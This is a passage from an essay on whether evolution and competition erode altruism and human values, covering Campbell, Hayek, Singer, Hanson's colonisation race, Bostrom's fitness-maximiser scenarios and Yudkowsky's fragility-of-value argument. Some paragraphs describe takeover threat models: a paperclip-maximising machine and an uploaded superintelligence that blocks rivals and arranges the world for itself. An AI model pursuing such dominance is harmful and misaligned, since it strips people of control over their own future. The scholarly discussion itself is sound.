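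Lewis therefore gave people a good reason to start from inherited values but a much weaker reason to leave them unchanged, so people still have to decide which values to keep.

### Campbell's case for moral tradition

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought a tradition's long survival counted in its favour. In his 1975 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, which the journal *Zygon* reprinted in 1976 as *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, he accused his profession of attacking religious morality without adequate scientific grounds. Campbell described his own outlook as materialist, but he thought preachers in ancient cities, who saw selfishness as the danger, had understood the problem better than psychologists, who treated guilt and self-denial as illnesses.

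Campbell started from a problem Darwin had seen, that within a tribe the brave leave fewer children than the cowardly. Soldier ants escape this problem because they are sterile, so an ant that dies for the nest leaves no fewer offspring than one that runs away. Campbell inferred that genes could never have made people as cooperative as ants. Yet people in ancient Egypt, China and Mexico divided their labour, stored food and sometimes died for one another on a scale that no other vertebrate approaches. He concluded that culture must have made this cooperation possible by working against selfish tendencies that genetic selection kept renewing.

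Culture could do this without anyone understanding how. Groups vary in their customs, and some prosper, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Children then absorb the successful customs along with the useless ones. After many generations the result may be "a tradition wiser than any of the persons transmitting it".

Campbell illustrated the conflict with an imaginary meter running from 0 for complete selfishness to 100 for complete altruism. One spring pulls behaviour towards 30, the level that genetic selection favours, and another pulls it towards 100, the level that preachers demand. Behaviour settles at perhaps 50, while the best compromise between individual and society is 60. Campbell made up the numbers, but the model explains why a moral code might ask for more than anyone should do. If the springs behave like ordinary ones and preachers asked only for 60, behaviour would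 fall to about 39. The model also explains why the Ten Commandments include one against coveting but none in favour of looking after oneself.

Campbell's evidence was a sketchy survey in which the ancient civilisations of China, India, Mesopotamia, Egypt, Peru and Mexico all preached against selfishness and cowardice. This fits his theory, but we would also expect it if selfishness were mainly a product of city life. He admitted that other common prohibitions puzzled him, such as those on gossip and on sex that could not lead to children. He called the whole address speculation and said he had already changed his mind once about a crucial part of it.

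He recommended a "grudging, skeptical respect" for tradition. Geneticists oppose anything that raises the mutation rate, because most changes to a complex organism are harmful or have no effect, and he thought that changes to a complex morality carry a similar risk. But evolved wisdom is always about past conditions, and he judged that modern weapons had made military patriotism obsolete and that taboos against birth control were no longer useful either. He also doubted that selection still improves the customs of nations, because nations are now few and so large that changes in one alter the conditions for all the others. This worry resembles what Robin Hanson would later call cultural drift.

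This is a defence of tradition by its consequences. Campbell said that no science of ethics could prove that people ought to go on living in large cooperative groups. It could only show which habits would help people who already want to live that way. On his account, the concern for others that moral traditions instil has instrumental value, and his argument gives no reason to preserve it if something else would hold a city together equally well.

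A custom can also survive because it strengthens a social system while being terrible for some of the people in it. Campbell noted that ancient burials wasted tools, work animals and often human workers, and he inferred that belief in an afterlife must have helped society enough to outweigh the loss. He may have been right, but a servant killed to accompany a dead master gained nothing from the kingdom's stability. A custom's survival therefore gives reformers little more than a reason to look for hidden benefits before they abolish it.

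### Hayek on solidarity as a danger

The economist Friedrich Hayek cited Campbell with approval and shared his respect for customs that nobody designed. In "The Three Sources of Human Values", a 1978 lecture that closes his *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), Hayek argued that human values come from genes, from deliberate reasoning and, most importantly, from learned rules that spread because the groups that followed them prospered. But while Campbell thought these rules restrain inherited selfishness, Hayek thought they chiefly restrain inherited solidarity.

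He reasoned that human instincts developed over some 50,000 generations in bands of fifteen to forty people who pursued common aims, shared food according to need and defended their territory against outsiders. Large societies have existed for perhaps 500 generations. He thought they became possible when some people broke the band's rules by bartering with strangers, claiming land as their own or lending money at interest. These breaches were "so many falls from grace", but the groups that tolerated them grew.

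Hayek wrote that market morality involves "withholding from the known needy neighbours what they might require" in order to serve thousands of unknown people. For example, a farmer's neighbour may want his spare grain at the usual price, while a town three days away, where the harvest has failed, offers double. The farmer knows nothing about the town except the price it offers, but by selling there he feeds people who need the grain more. If everyone always served the need they could see, the town would starve. Hayek argued that no planner could do as well, because no planner could gather what all these people know about their own circumstances.

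Hayek made the clearest case for thinking that inherited altruism can do harm. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he claimed that if everyone treated their neighbours as themselves, comparatively few people could live and multiply. He thought socialism appealed to instincts suited to life in small bands and would impoverish much of humanity if it governed a modern economy.

The argument has limits, some of which Hayek acknowledged. Prices respond to money as well as need, so if the distant town were rich but not hungry, it might buy the grain for its racehorses while the neighbour went hungry. Hayek accepted a minimum income for people who could not earn enough in the market, which helps strangers through a general rule while prices still guide trade. He also wrote that solidarity and altruism still matter within smaller groups, and that people would "crush" their families if they ran them by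 the rules of the market. He concluded that we must "learn to live in two sorts of world at once". He objected to altruism as the governing principle of a large economy, but he did not want people to lose it.

Hayek was less clear about why the large order is worth having. He credited it with sustaining many more people, but he was "not so certain" that it had increased their pleasure, and Moore had already explained why a larger population need not be better. Hayek defended a liberal order as desirable but also held that it frustrates human desires, which the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2013) describes as an apparent contradiction. Some readers blame this on W. W. Bartley, who edited *The Fatal Conceit*, but the blog notes that the 1978 lecture contains the same argument. Hayek's best answer is probably that people who would otherwise starve have a strong interest in the order that feeds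 them. That is a moral reason that depends on concern for people we will never meet.

Hayek's deference to tradition raises another difficulty. Like Lewis, he held that people may criticise a rule only by showing that it conflicts with the rest of their morality, though he added the test of whether the rule helps to maintain the wider order. But on his own account, the first moneylenders and private landowners did not meet this standard, because they broke rules their neighbours held sacred simply to benefit themselves. If their bands had enforced tradition more effectively, the market would never have developed.

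### Trust between strangers

Markets also depend on motives that they do not reliably produce. Hayek listed honesty and the keeping of contracts among the rules of the large order. A merchant may keep a promise to protect a reputation, but every merchant sometimes has a chance to cheat undetected. Courts can't examine every sack of grain, and judges can take bribes. Campbell had described the general problem three years before Hayek's lecture. Even if everyone understands that a restraint would benefit them all, each person still gains by evading it. He thought legal restrictions might fail without strong "internalized, individual, altruistic restraint".

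People acquire much of that restraint in families and among friends. The essay *Is the Great Society in “Ideological Disequilibrium”?*, on the website Libertarianism.org, uses this point to reply to Hayek. It argues that large-scale exchange needs the support of lasting small groups, and that a public morality which ranks reciprocity above love and unrewarded giving would weaken these groups. If so, market values might gradually damage the small groups that the market requires.

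The reply is sound, but honesty and fairness are not the same as altruism. A merchant who would never cheat a customer may feel no sympathy for a beggar. The reply shows that a large economy needs people who respect others' claims even when they could profit by ignoring them. It does not show that sharing according to visible need is a good way to allocate grain, so both Hayek and his critics could be right.

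The evidence doesn't settle whether Hayek or Campbell had the better account of instinct. Campbell allowed that small, inbred bands that often wiped one another out might have favoured more genetic altruism than cities did. People may well have inherited both solidarity with their companions and a readiness to take advantage of them. In the valley, Campbell would worry about the indifferent families spreading, while Hayek would worry if the founders tried to supply a nation the way they look after a neighbour.

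### Rebelling against selection

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins gave a reason to doubt Campbell and Hayek's view that a tradition which had spread was likely to be useful. He suggested that ideas, which he called memes, spread as genes do, because of their effects on their own copying. Belief in hellfire might persist because it frightens people into passing it on, even if it doesn't benefit them or their society. Dawkins thought that humans alone could "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", both genes and memes. He hoped that people would deliberately cultivate a disinterested altruism that he believed had no place in nature.

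In *The Selfish Gene*, "selfish" is a metaphor and does not describe people's motives. Dawkins wrote in the first edition that "we are born selfish", but in the thirtieth-anniversary edition he asked readers to delete the sentence.

Lewis would have asked what standard the rebels use. Dawkins's own example of successful rebellion, contraception, suggests an answer, since couples who use it act on desires that natural selection gave them while preventing the reproduction that explains why those desires evolved. The rebels, like Huxley's gardener, are therefore part of nature themselves. But rebellion does not in itself lead to altruism, and Dawkins preferred generosity because he already valued it. A person can rebel equally well by remaining childless and spending everything on their own pleasure.

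The American biologist George Williams, whose work on selection within groups Campbell had used, went further in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* (1988). T. H. Huxley had said that ethical progress means combating the cosmic process, and Williams thought modern biology justified an even harsher judgement of nature. He described natural selection as a process that maximises short-sighted selfishness. Biologists had by then reported, for example, that male langur monkeys take over a troop and kill its infants, which lets the mothers bear the newcomers' young sooner. Williams regarded morality as an accidental capability produced by a process that normally works against it.

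If Williams was right, people who value morality can't expect selection to maintain it, and the founders of the valley have reason to act early. But selection also produced the langur mother's care for her infant, so Williams, like Spencer, needed a standard other than nature to tell selection's good products from its bad ones. On his theory, the capacity to have such a standard was an accident, though Sidgwick's point about the origins of beliefs applies here too.

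### How reasoning can extend concern

Williams did not explain how an accidental capacity could lead people to care about strangers, but the philosopher Peter Singer had proposed an explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer accepted that concern for others began with kin and with partners who return favours, and argued that reasoning then extends this concern further than natural selection would have. He later used evolutionary explanations to discredit some moral intuitions.

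The process begins when people have to justify their conduct to a group. "Because it benefits me" will not persuade the others, so a speaker must offer a reason they could accept. Suppose a villager says the group should help her brother because he is in pain. Someone may point out that a man from the next village is also in pain. She can answer that he is an outsider, but she then has to explain why that matters, and people in the next village could say the same of her brother. If she finds no relevant difference, consistency requires her to count the stranger's pain as well. Singer concluded that this reasoning eventually leads to equal consideration for the interests of every being that can suffer.

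Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may not know where it will take them. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes is said to have opened Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible, followed the proof back step by step, and been convinced. Singer thought moral argument could similarly lead people to conclusions they did not want. He cited British blood donors as evidence that concern does reach strangers, since they received no payment and would never learn whom they had helped.

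This gives inherited altruism a different role from the ones Campbell and Hayek gave it. People start from it and may later correct it, for instance when they notice that they feel more for one photographed child than for a thousand they can't see. On this view, it would be a mistake to preserve inherited altruism exactly as selection left it, and also a mistake to discard it at the outset, because reasoning would then have nothing to start from.

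The first step is the weak one. An indifferent family in the valley can propose that every household look after itself, a rule that treats everyone alike and that they could defend in public without contradiction. They can also decline to justify themselves at all. The villager would be inconsistent if she refused to help the stranger, but only because she already thinks her brother's pain gives other people a reason to act. Someone who has never thought this can reason without error and remain indifferent.

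Singer also considered why selection had not eliminated people whose reasoning led them to help strangers to their own detriment. He answered that reasoning helps people enough in the rest of life to outweigh this disadvantage. His explanation works if evolution can't produce the intelligence without the wider concern. The indifferent families are a problem for this explanation because they may be just as intelligent as the founders and still give none of their harvest to strangers.

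## The argument that competition could remove everything of value, 1998 to 2009

Singer expected wider concern to survive because it comes with intelligence, which is useful in other parts of life. Some astronomers had been more hopeful. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman reasoned that aggressive societies would destroy themselves before they could settle much of the galaxy. A year later Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilisations which gave up material growth for other goals would survive the limits of their own star systems, so the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". The economist Robin Hanson quoted both arguments in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) as examples of social theory by intuition, and built a formal model of how interstellar colonists would behave. In his model, restrained or spiritual colonists do not have the survival advantage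 that the astronomers expected.

### Colonists at the frontier

Hanson assumed that useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, separated by almost empty space. Colonies spread by launching "seeds", vessels that carry whatever a new colony needs. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way, but one that lands at an unoccupied oasis grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis against claimants who travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so each oasis goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson also assumed that technology has stopped improving, that colonists want different things, and that each colony decides for itself what to do.

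The model depends on how many of a colony's seeds survive the journey:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources the colony has for seeds when it launches them, C is the resources needed to make one seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive on average. A colony that has the resources for 1,000 seeds, of which one in 500 survives, has a G of 2. Hanson showed that G must fall to 1 at the very front of the expansion. If it were 2, a colony could launch earlier, with half the resources, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, and the same reasoning would then apply to them. Selection continues until the colonists at the front have used every surplus to go faster and are moving as fast as they can without dying out.

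Colonists who want something besides expansion therefore fall behind. Suppose two peoples spread in trips of ten light years, each taking 20 years at half the speed of light. One puts all its growth into further growth and is ready to launch after 100 years. The other spends a tenth of each year's growth on schools, music and care for the sick, and needs about 111 years to become as large. After a million years the first has advanced about 83,000 light years and the second, at best, about 76,000. The second would actually do worse, because it would keep finding the good oases already occupied. The second people could keep to the faster schedule by launching fewer seeds, but then fewer than one per colony would survive, and its line would disappear from the front.

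Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons", consuming the kindling and leaving the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind through bad luck would still have their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

The winners need not be selfish in the ordinary sense. A colony at the front gives up every comfort for its distant descendants, and Hanson calculated that colonists in a steadily advancing wave would have infinite patience for investments whose returns kept pace with the wave. Such colonists resemble Darwin's bees more than the valley's indifferent families. Competition eliminates any aim that uses resources without adding speed, including helping a stranger.

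Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, retold the model in plain language and made its limits clearer. He put at least a 5 per cent chance on its assumptions applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He thought frontier colonists would spend little on luxuries but could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives. He also described how a strong central government could prevent the race if it lasted a million years and kept all colonists close to one standard personality. It would have to act before many varied colonists had a long lead, because after that its threats and rewards could not reach them. Hanson neither praised nor condemned the frontier, and said his attitude to it would have to depend on the realistic alternatives.

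The frontier is also only a thin shell around a much larger volume. Hanson noted that a colony could leave a few people behind almost without slowing down, and that those people could fill the abandoned regions with life. The race would select against their habits only weakly, so they might value almost anything. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises another difficulty by contrasting this with long-distance settlement, which takes few generations and limited resources, although competition might change that strategy too. Hanson's conclusion is convincing for a long, uncoordinated race in short stages, but he did not show that such a race will happen.

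### Two futures without anyone to enjoy them

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competition might destroy what people value even if nobody left the solar system. He began with the opposing view, which he called Panglossian after Voltaire's optimist Dr Pangloss. On this view, evolution has led from unconscious specks to creatures with minds and language, and in the last few centuries technology has brought longer lives and more freedom to enjoy them. Further evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will therefore probably be good as well.

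Bostrom's first objection is that our record of past progress can't by itself show that progress was likely. If life began on many planets and died out on 99.9 per cent of them before anyone there could wonder about it, everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken history of success. We should therefore expect to see a history like ours whether such success is common or extremely rare. His other objection is that even if progress so far was almost inevitable, the conditions that made minds and pleasures useful may not last. He supported this with two scenarios.

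The first scenario starts with *uploading*, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Uploaded people copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Uploads can then hire an arithmetic module to do their accounts, a language module to put their thoughts into words, or an executive module to manage their lives. Some prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. Eventually there may be no place in the economy for anything organised like a human mind.

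Bostrom thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon. But he feared that the new combinations might have no consciousness at all, as most people assume of corporations, which we value only for what they do for people. A society of such things could be richer and more intricate than ours, but Bostrom called it, in a sense, "an uninhabited society", because it would contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

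In the second scenario, consciousness survives without enjoyment. Bostrom listed activities that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and scientific discovery. A taste for these things helped our ancestors reproduce, but in a future economy the fittest workers might be those who do only dull, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

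Bostrom called agents that keep consciousness and such activities *eudaemonic*, from the Greek word for a flourishing life. Their competitors are *fitness-maximisers*, which devote everything to survival, growth and reproduction. He gave no evidence that efficient minds would be unconscious or joyless. He allowed that modules might work well only when tailored to one another, so that the most efficient unit would be about as complex as a human being. He meant his scenarios to show only that the Panglossian's confidence is unjustified, so they only have to be possible.

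### Motives that no longer fit

Bostrom argued that people could evolve into joyless workers, even though they have kept their pleasures through thousands of years of competition, because human beings are in "an evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but very few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, because evolution has not had time to adjust to contraception.

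If technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would probably adjust human desires to favor having more children. Later generations might want descendants for their own sake, or feel a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture could produce the same result faster. Bostrom cited the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects contraception, whose women had nine children on average.

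Human biology also slows the process, because a child takes many years to grow up. Uploads could make adult copies of themselves immediately. If a population of uploads doubled every week, it would be about a million times as large after twenty weeks. No economy could grow at that rate for long, even by colonising space in every direction at the speed of light. Average income would fall until people could barely afford to copy themselves, and a government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

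Bostrom used this to explain why Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would keep workers poor, has seemed wrong for two centuries. Incomes rose because people did not want as many children as they could have, and could not have them quickly. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, but much of today's kindness may depend on the same period of plenty, because sending money to a distant stranger is easier for someone who has more than enough to live on.

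A defender of the Panglossian view can reply that people danced and told jokes long before the present disequilibrium, when life was hard. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a handicap that only a fit peacock can bear, which makes it reliable evidence of fitness, so peahens evolved to find it attractive. Wit and music may similarly advertise a good brain. Some displays also benefit other people, as when a rich man pays for something his whole town can use. If future agents still have to impress one another, perhaps art and generosity will survive for that reason.

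Bostrom gave three reasons for doubting this. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying may not need mates. Advanced agents may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by its humor. And even if such display continues, it may not be worth having. Bostrom wrote that future displays might be like the nightingale's song or more like the toad's croak. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and macho posturing can lead to gang violence.

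### Extinction, a shrinking share, and the plague

Competitors can displace eudaemonic agents in two ways. They can take the agents' resources until no eudaemonic agents are left, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or they can multiply without reducing the number of eudaemonic agents, who then own a shrinking share of the world.

The valley is an example of the milder outcome. After 96 generations it has as many kind people as at the start, and they are one in a hundred only because the other families have grown about 9,400-fold. If the valley had room for everyone, a founder might doubt that the kind families had lost anything.

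Bostrom answered that fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes, and he called this a disaster even if no eudaemonic agent came to any harm. This is a consequentialist judgement that assumes more good lives are better than fewer. Someone who values kindness as an existing way of life, and has no wish to spread it, could be satisfied with one secure village. But Bostrom also questioned whether the eudaemonic minority could forever prevent stronger neighbours from taking its property.

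Some people might accept either outcome because they think fitter agents have a better claim to the world. Bostrom thought few would say this openly, but many might half believe it out of deference to the natural order. He asked readers to imagine a plague that killed every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think the result was good.

The example shows that fitness is not sufficient for worth, as Sidgwick and Moore had argued with similar cases, but not that every fitter successor would be worse than us. A germ cannot enjoy its life, but the valley's indifferent families can, and someone who welcomed them as successors could cite their contentment without mentioning their fitness.

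### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom considered two ways to prevent competition from eliminating eudaemonic agents, if it would otherwise do so. People could stop fitness-maximisers from arising, or they could change the conditions of life so that eudaemonic agents were the fit ones.

Some prevention would be easy. Uploads could check every copy against the original before running it, and doctors could scan embryos for unwanted mutations. But a new character can also emerge when someone combines modules, enhances an ability, grows up or encounters a new idea. A society could exclude all of these only by banning experiments and freezing its own organisation, and Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up all leisure to get ahead, and there is no ethical way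 to remove them. He concluded that prevention could help only in particular cases, for example through laws against building powerful artificial minds hostile to human values.

Bostrom therefore preferred to change which traits are fit. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already determine which kinds of people prosper, as Dewey had argued against Huxley. Bostrom denied that his policy would mean helping the weak, because a society's rules partly define who is strong. Banning the outsourcing of mental work would be wasteful, since outsourcing is often the best way to do a job. Taxing it, and using the revenue to support eudaemonic minds, would limit it to the tasks where it brings the greatest returns.

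Bostrom also did not want to eliminate every other kind of agent. People benefit from many species unlike themselves, and eudaemonic agents could benefit from unconscious machines. If eudaemonic agents own 90 of 100 units of wealth, and such machines increase the total to 1,000, they are better off even if their share falls to 30 per cent, because they then own 300 units. On his view, a falling share is harmful only if it reduces the amount eudaemonic agents have.

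Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might fail without this tax. An economist might question the need for a tax, because people who value a eudaemonic life can spend their own money on it, just as people today divide their income between saving and pleasure without special help.

Property rights are never perfectly secure. Powerful fitness-maximisers could rob others or get laws passed in their own favour, and because they are more productive, they would probably gain more resources than they lost. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, unclaimed resources in space would go to whoever reached them first, as in Hanson's race.

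Values can also change. Eudaemonic agents or their offspring may sometimes turn into fitness-maximisers, and the eudaemonic population will gradually disappear unless at least as many agents change in the other direction. Bostrom suggested a precaution he called a safety pact. Before altering its own mind, an upload could copy itself and authorise the copy to reverse the change if the original would not have approved of the result.

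His remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want such life to exist in the distant future, but each knows their contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, even though all of them might have preferred that everyone pay. Bostrom's argument depends most directly on altruism here, because people who cared only about themselves would not want to pay for a future they won't live to enjoy, even if everyone else did.

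A single country could introduce these taxes and subsidies, but Bostrom argued that selection would then reappear at a higher level, between countries. Suppose the valley's founders tax families that never help a neighbour and give the money to those that do, so that kind couples can also afford 2.2 children. Indifferent families will then no longer displace kind ones within the valley. But if the policy makes the valley poorer, and the people beyond the pass have no such policy, they will grow richer and more numerous until the valley has to give up its subsidies or submit. The founders might foresee this and abandon the policy early.

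Darwin thought competition between tribes would preserve sympathy, while Bostrom expected competition between powers to destroy whatever each power protected at home. They can both be right. Members' willingness to die for one another helps a tribe in war, but subsidising poetry probably doesn't. Loyalty to one's own group may therefore survive conditions that eliminate play. Concern for outsiders is less likely to survive, because it takes resources from the group and strengthens its rivals.

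Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It would have no external rivals to punish it for spending resources on things other than growth. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone held and that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, as long as it could still step in when one became dangerous. To hold together across interstellar distances, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to have only offspring with the same desire. It could also postpone colonisation until it knew how to do this.

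He considered whether war might produce the same outcome. Eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers would probably not fight as two opposing camps, since each side would need allies from the other. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning one and be secure afterwards. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, and war would be a destructive and dangerous way to create it.

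The argument is strong if one accepts its premises, especially that a eudaemonic life remains a competitive handicap. Later writers have argued that agents with good values could compete almost as well as agents without them, in which case much less coordination would be necessary. Bostrom's own worry that eudaemonic agents would not keep their values over the eons also applies to whoever controls a singleton. A singleton has no rivals, so nothing outside it would penalize a change for the worse. His proposal to build obedience to the laws into every colonist would preserve bad laws as well as good ones.

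Bostrom recognised much of this danger. He said he did not know whether evolution was heading for either scenario. Even if it was, he added, what anyone should promote now would be a separate question, because a singleton that reduced some risks might increase others, including the risk of a permanent and oppressive world regime. *Existential Risks* (2002), his earlier survey of threats to humanity's whole future, had already listed both a repressive global regime and the erosion of human values by evolution. Others have since pressed the objection to world government much harder. But Bostrom did not think the question could simply wait because, as he explained in the survey, such an erosion of values might take a very long time to finish and still be impossible to stop once it had begun.

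### Love from a loveless process

Bostrom assumed that a good future needs consciousness and enjoyment. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the design of safe artificial intelligence, asked where such standards come from and how much of them a future could lose. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008) is a dialogue about how an unloving universe could produce creatures that love.

One speaker gives the usual evolutionary answers, and the other keeps finding cases they don't cover, such as mothers who love their adopted children and some people who have died for their friends. The first speaker replies that people act on feelings and don't calculate their genetic interests, and that someone with devoted friends was more formidable than someone whose allies would leave in bad times.

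Gandhi is the hardest case to explain, because he tried to serve people who did not serve him in return. Yudkowsky, like Singer, started his explanation from arguments about what the group should do. He added a preference for simple principles, which can turn empathy and a sense of fairness into the rule that one should not hurt anyone.

Natural selection does not relieve a dying gazelle's pain, because relief would not affect its reproduction. A person who feels even a moment of pity is therefore kinder than the process that produced people. Yudkowsky explained this difference by arguing that evolution is too crude a process to build its own criterion into minds. Instead of a single desire to spread their genes, people evolved many separate desires, for children, friends, beauty and fairness.

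Yudkowsky's account also helps explain why Bostrom's scenarios are a threat. If love exists because selection could not produce minds that pursued fitness directly, then minds that can pursue it directly do not need love. An upload that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would not need to feel affection for them. Later minds may not share the limitation that led to love, so the Panglossian may be wrong to expect evolution to produce something like it again.

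The questioner still feels that something wonderful happened. Yudkowsky agreed and accepted the phrase "moral miracle", but said it was a miracle only by the standards of the morality that resulted. In his view, no standard outside that morality makes love good, and no argument for love would persuade a mind that started with no values. He did not think this gave anyone a reason to love less. At the end of the dialogue, distant descendants ask their parents why they are able to love, and the parents answer that they loved too and created their children to love. The chain began with "lovers created by something that did not love", and love continues after that because people who have it choose to pass it on.

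In a comment below the essay, one reader objected that parents and partners could cooperate without love, which also causes broken hearts and unreasonable demands. Another reader answered that valuing love is not a belief and so can't be a biased one. But people can give up a value when they see the harm it causes. Still, the first reader's objection doesn't apply to anyone who values love as an end and would still want it after finding a less painful way to raise children.

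### Losing one part of human value

*Value is Fragile* (2009) drew a far stronger conclusion. Yudkowsky claimed that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals, including the standards by which people revise their morals. He argued that human value has several parts and that losing just one can ruin everything.

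Yudkowsky illustrated this with imaginary minds that have nearly all of our values and control the whole future. A mind that lacked only boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third might make real discoveries but attach no value to experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this third mind, the closest of the three to Bostrom's uninhabited society, was possible.

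Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent being need not dislike repetition, because exploring is useful only up to a point. An efficient mind would search only while searching was useful, then use the best option it had found again and again. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way we evolved, and other minds need not share that wish.

Yudkowsky expected readers to call this view provincial, since an open-minded person might be happy to leave the future to beings with strange goals of their own. He said that he too would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But people who imagine such a galaxy usually assume that its inhabitants are conscious, learn things and enjoy their lives, and those assumptions come from human values. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not develop those values. It would turn everything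 it could reach into paperclips and have no reason to regret it. Lewis had argued that a reformer always judges by some part of the inherited morality. Yudkowsky agreed that improvement needs a standard, but located it in human brains.

Yudkowsky's examples show that a value can be a small part of a description of human nature and still have enormous effects. They are less persuasive evidence that almost any departure from our values would be ruinous, because each involves a single mind that pursues its goals to the limit unopposed. If one person in a million never felt bored, the world would hardly change. Yudkowsky also said that the full defence of his thesis relied on about three-quarters of his writing for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, so the essay states his conclusion more than it proves it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later asked whether the same reasoning would make human beings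 with slightly different values dangerous to one another.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with altruism. A man who never helps anyone and spends his life on good food, conversation and chess is a eudaemonic agent. The valley's indifferent families are too, because they are conscious, fairly content and free to enjoy themselves. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to regret them unless their descendants lose those things too.

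Competition may eliminate both altruism and enjoyment because each can lead people to spend resources on something other than their own lineage. The two also overlap, since Bostrom's list of things worth enjoying for their own sake includes love, friendship and parenting. And altruism needs somebody to benefit. In a world without consciousness, a machine might carry out every instruction a kind person would give, but nobody would benefit.

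Whether the loss of altruism alone would be one of Yudkowsky's fatal blows depends on how power is distributed. Among many roughly equal people who need one another, as in the valley, the loss leaves a stranger lying in the road but does not destroy most of what makes life good. Under a single ruler, it could be far worse. *Existential Risks* describes an uploaded mind that becomes vastly more intelligent than everyone else, prevents others from uploading, and arranges the world to suit itself. If that mind is an egoist, Bostrom wrote, the result might be "worse than worthless". Such a ruler could keep its curiosity, humour and love of novelty, but everyone else's life would depend on whether the ruler found them useful.

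## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value, 2005 to 2025

Yudkowsky thought that people could learn where love came from and go on loving as before. Other writers of the same decade argued that learning the origin of a moral conviction can be a good reason to drop it. In 2005 Peter Singer applied this argument to two imaginary cases. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would refuse to push someone in front of it to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene had suggested that natural selection gave people a horror of killing at close quarters, which humans have always been able to do, but not of killing with a switch. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing has been possible for a million years and the other for only two hundred.

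Singer wanted to discredit one kind of intuition and keep the rest of his ethics. But sympathy and fairness have evolutionary origins too. If an evolutionary origin discredits every value it explains, the valley's founders are not justified in believing that their kindness is worth keeping.

### The argument in three steps

An *evolutionary debunking argument* tries to show that a moral belief is unjustified because selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you have lost your reason for holding it.

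Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the reasoning a standard form, which comes to this:

1. People hold a certain evaluative belief because evolution disposed them to find it plausible.
2. Evolution does not track evaluative truth, so it could have given them this disposition even if the belief were false.
3. Therefore, unless they have independent support for the belief, they are not justified in holding it.

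Sidgwick had pointed out that even true beliefs have causes, so the first premise alone proves nothing. Kahane adds the case of Karl Marx, whose views on alienation some people have traced to a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. That would be no reason to reject the views, because Marx gave arguments that anyone can examine. In ethics, however, people often reach a point where they have no further argument. Someone who believes that pain is bad in itself, or kindness good in itself, eventually has to say that it just seems so. If evolution explains why it seems so, there may be no other support for the belief to examine.

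The argument applies to beliefs. A mother's love for her child is neither true nor false, so nobody can debunk it in this sense. But the founders could lose their justification for believing that such love is worth passing on.

The first premise also makes a large empirical claim. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, objects that debunkers have done too little to make their accounts of moral evolution plausible, and may have shown only that some highly questionable science conflicts with moral knowledge. Kahane thinks the details matter less than this suggests, because if a moral disposition spread by random genetic drift, or as a by-product of another trait, its origin would be even more like a coin toss. That is a fair reply for innate dispositions, but it doesn't cover beliefs that people reached by argument or learned from a tradition. Kahane himself doubts that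 any evolutionary story could explain all the moral beliefs that different cultures have held.

### Street's dilemma

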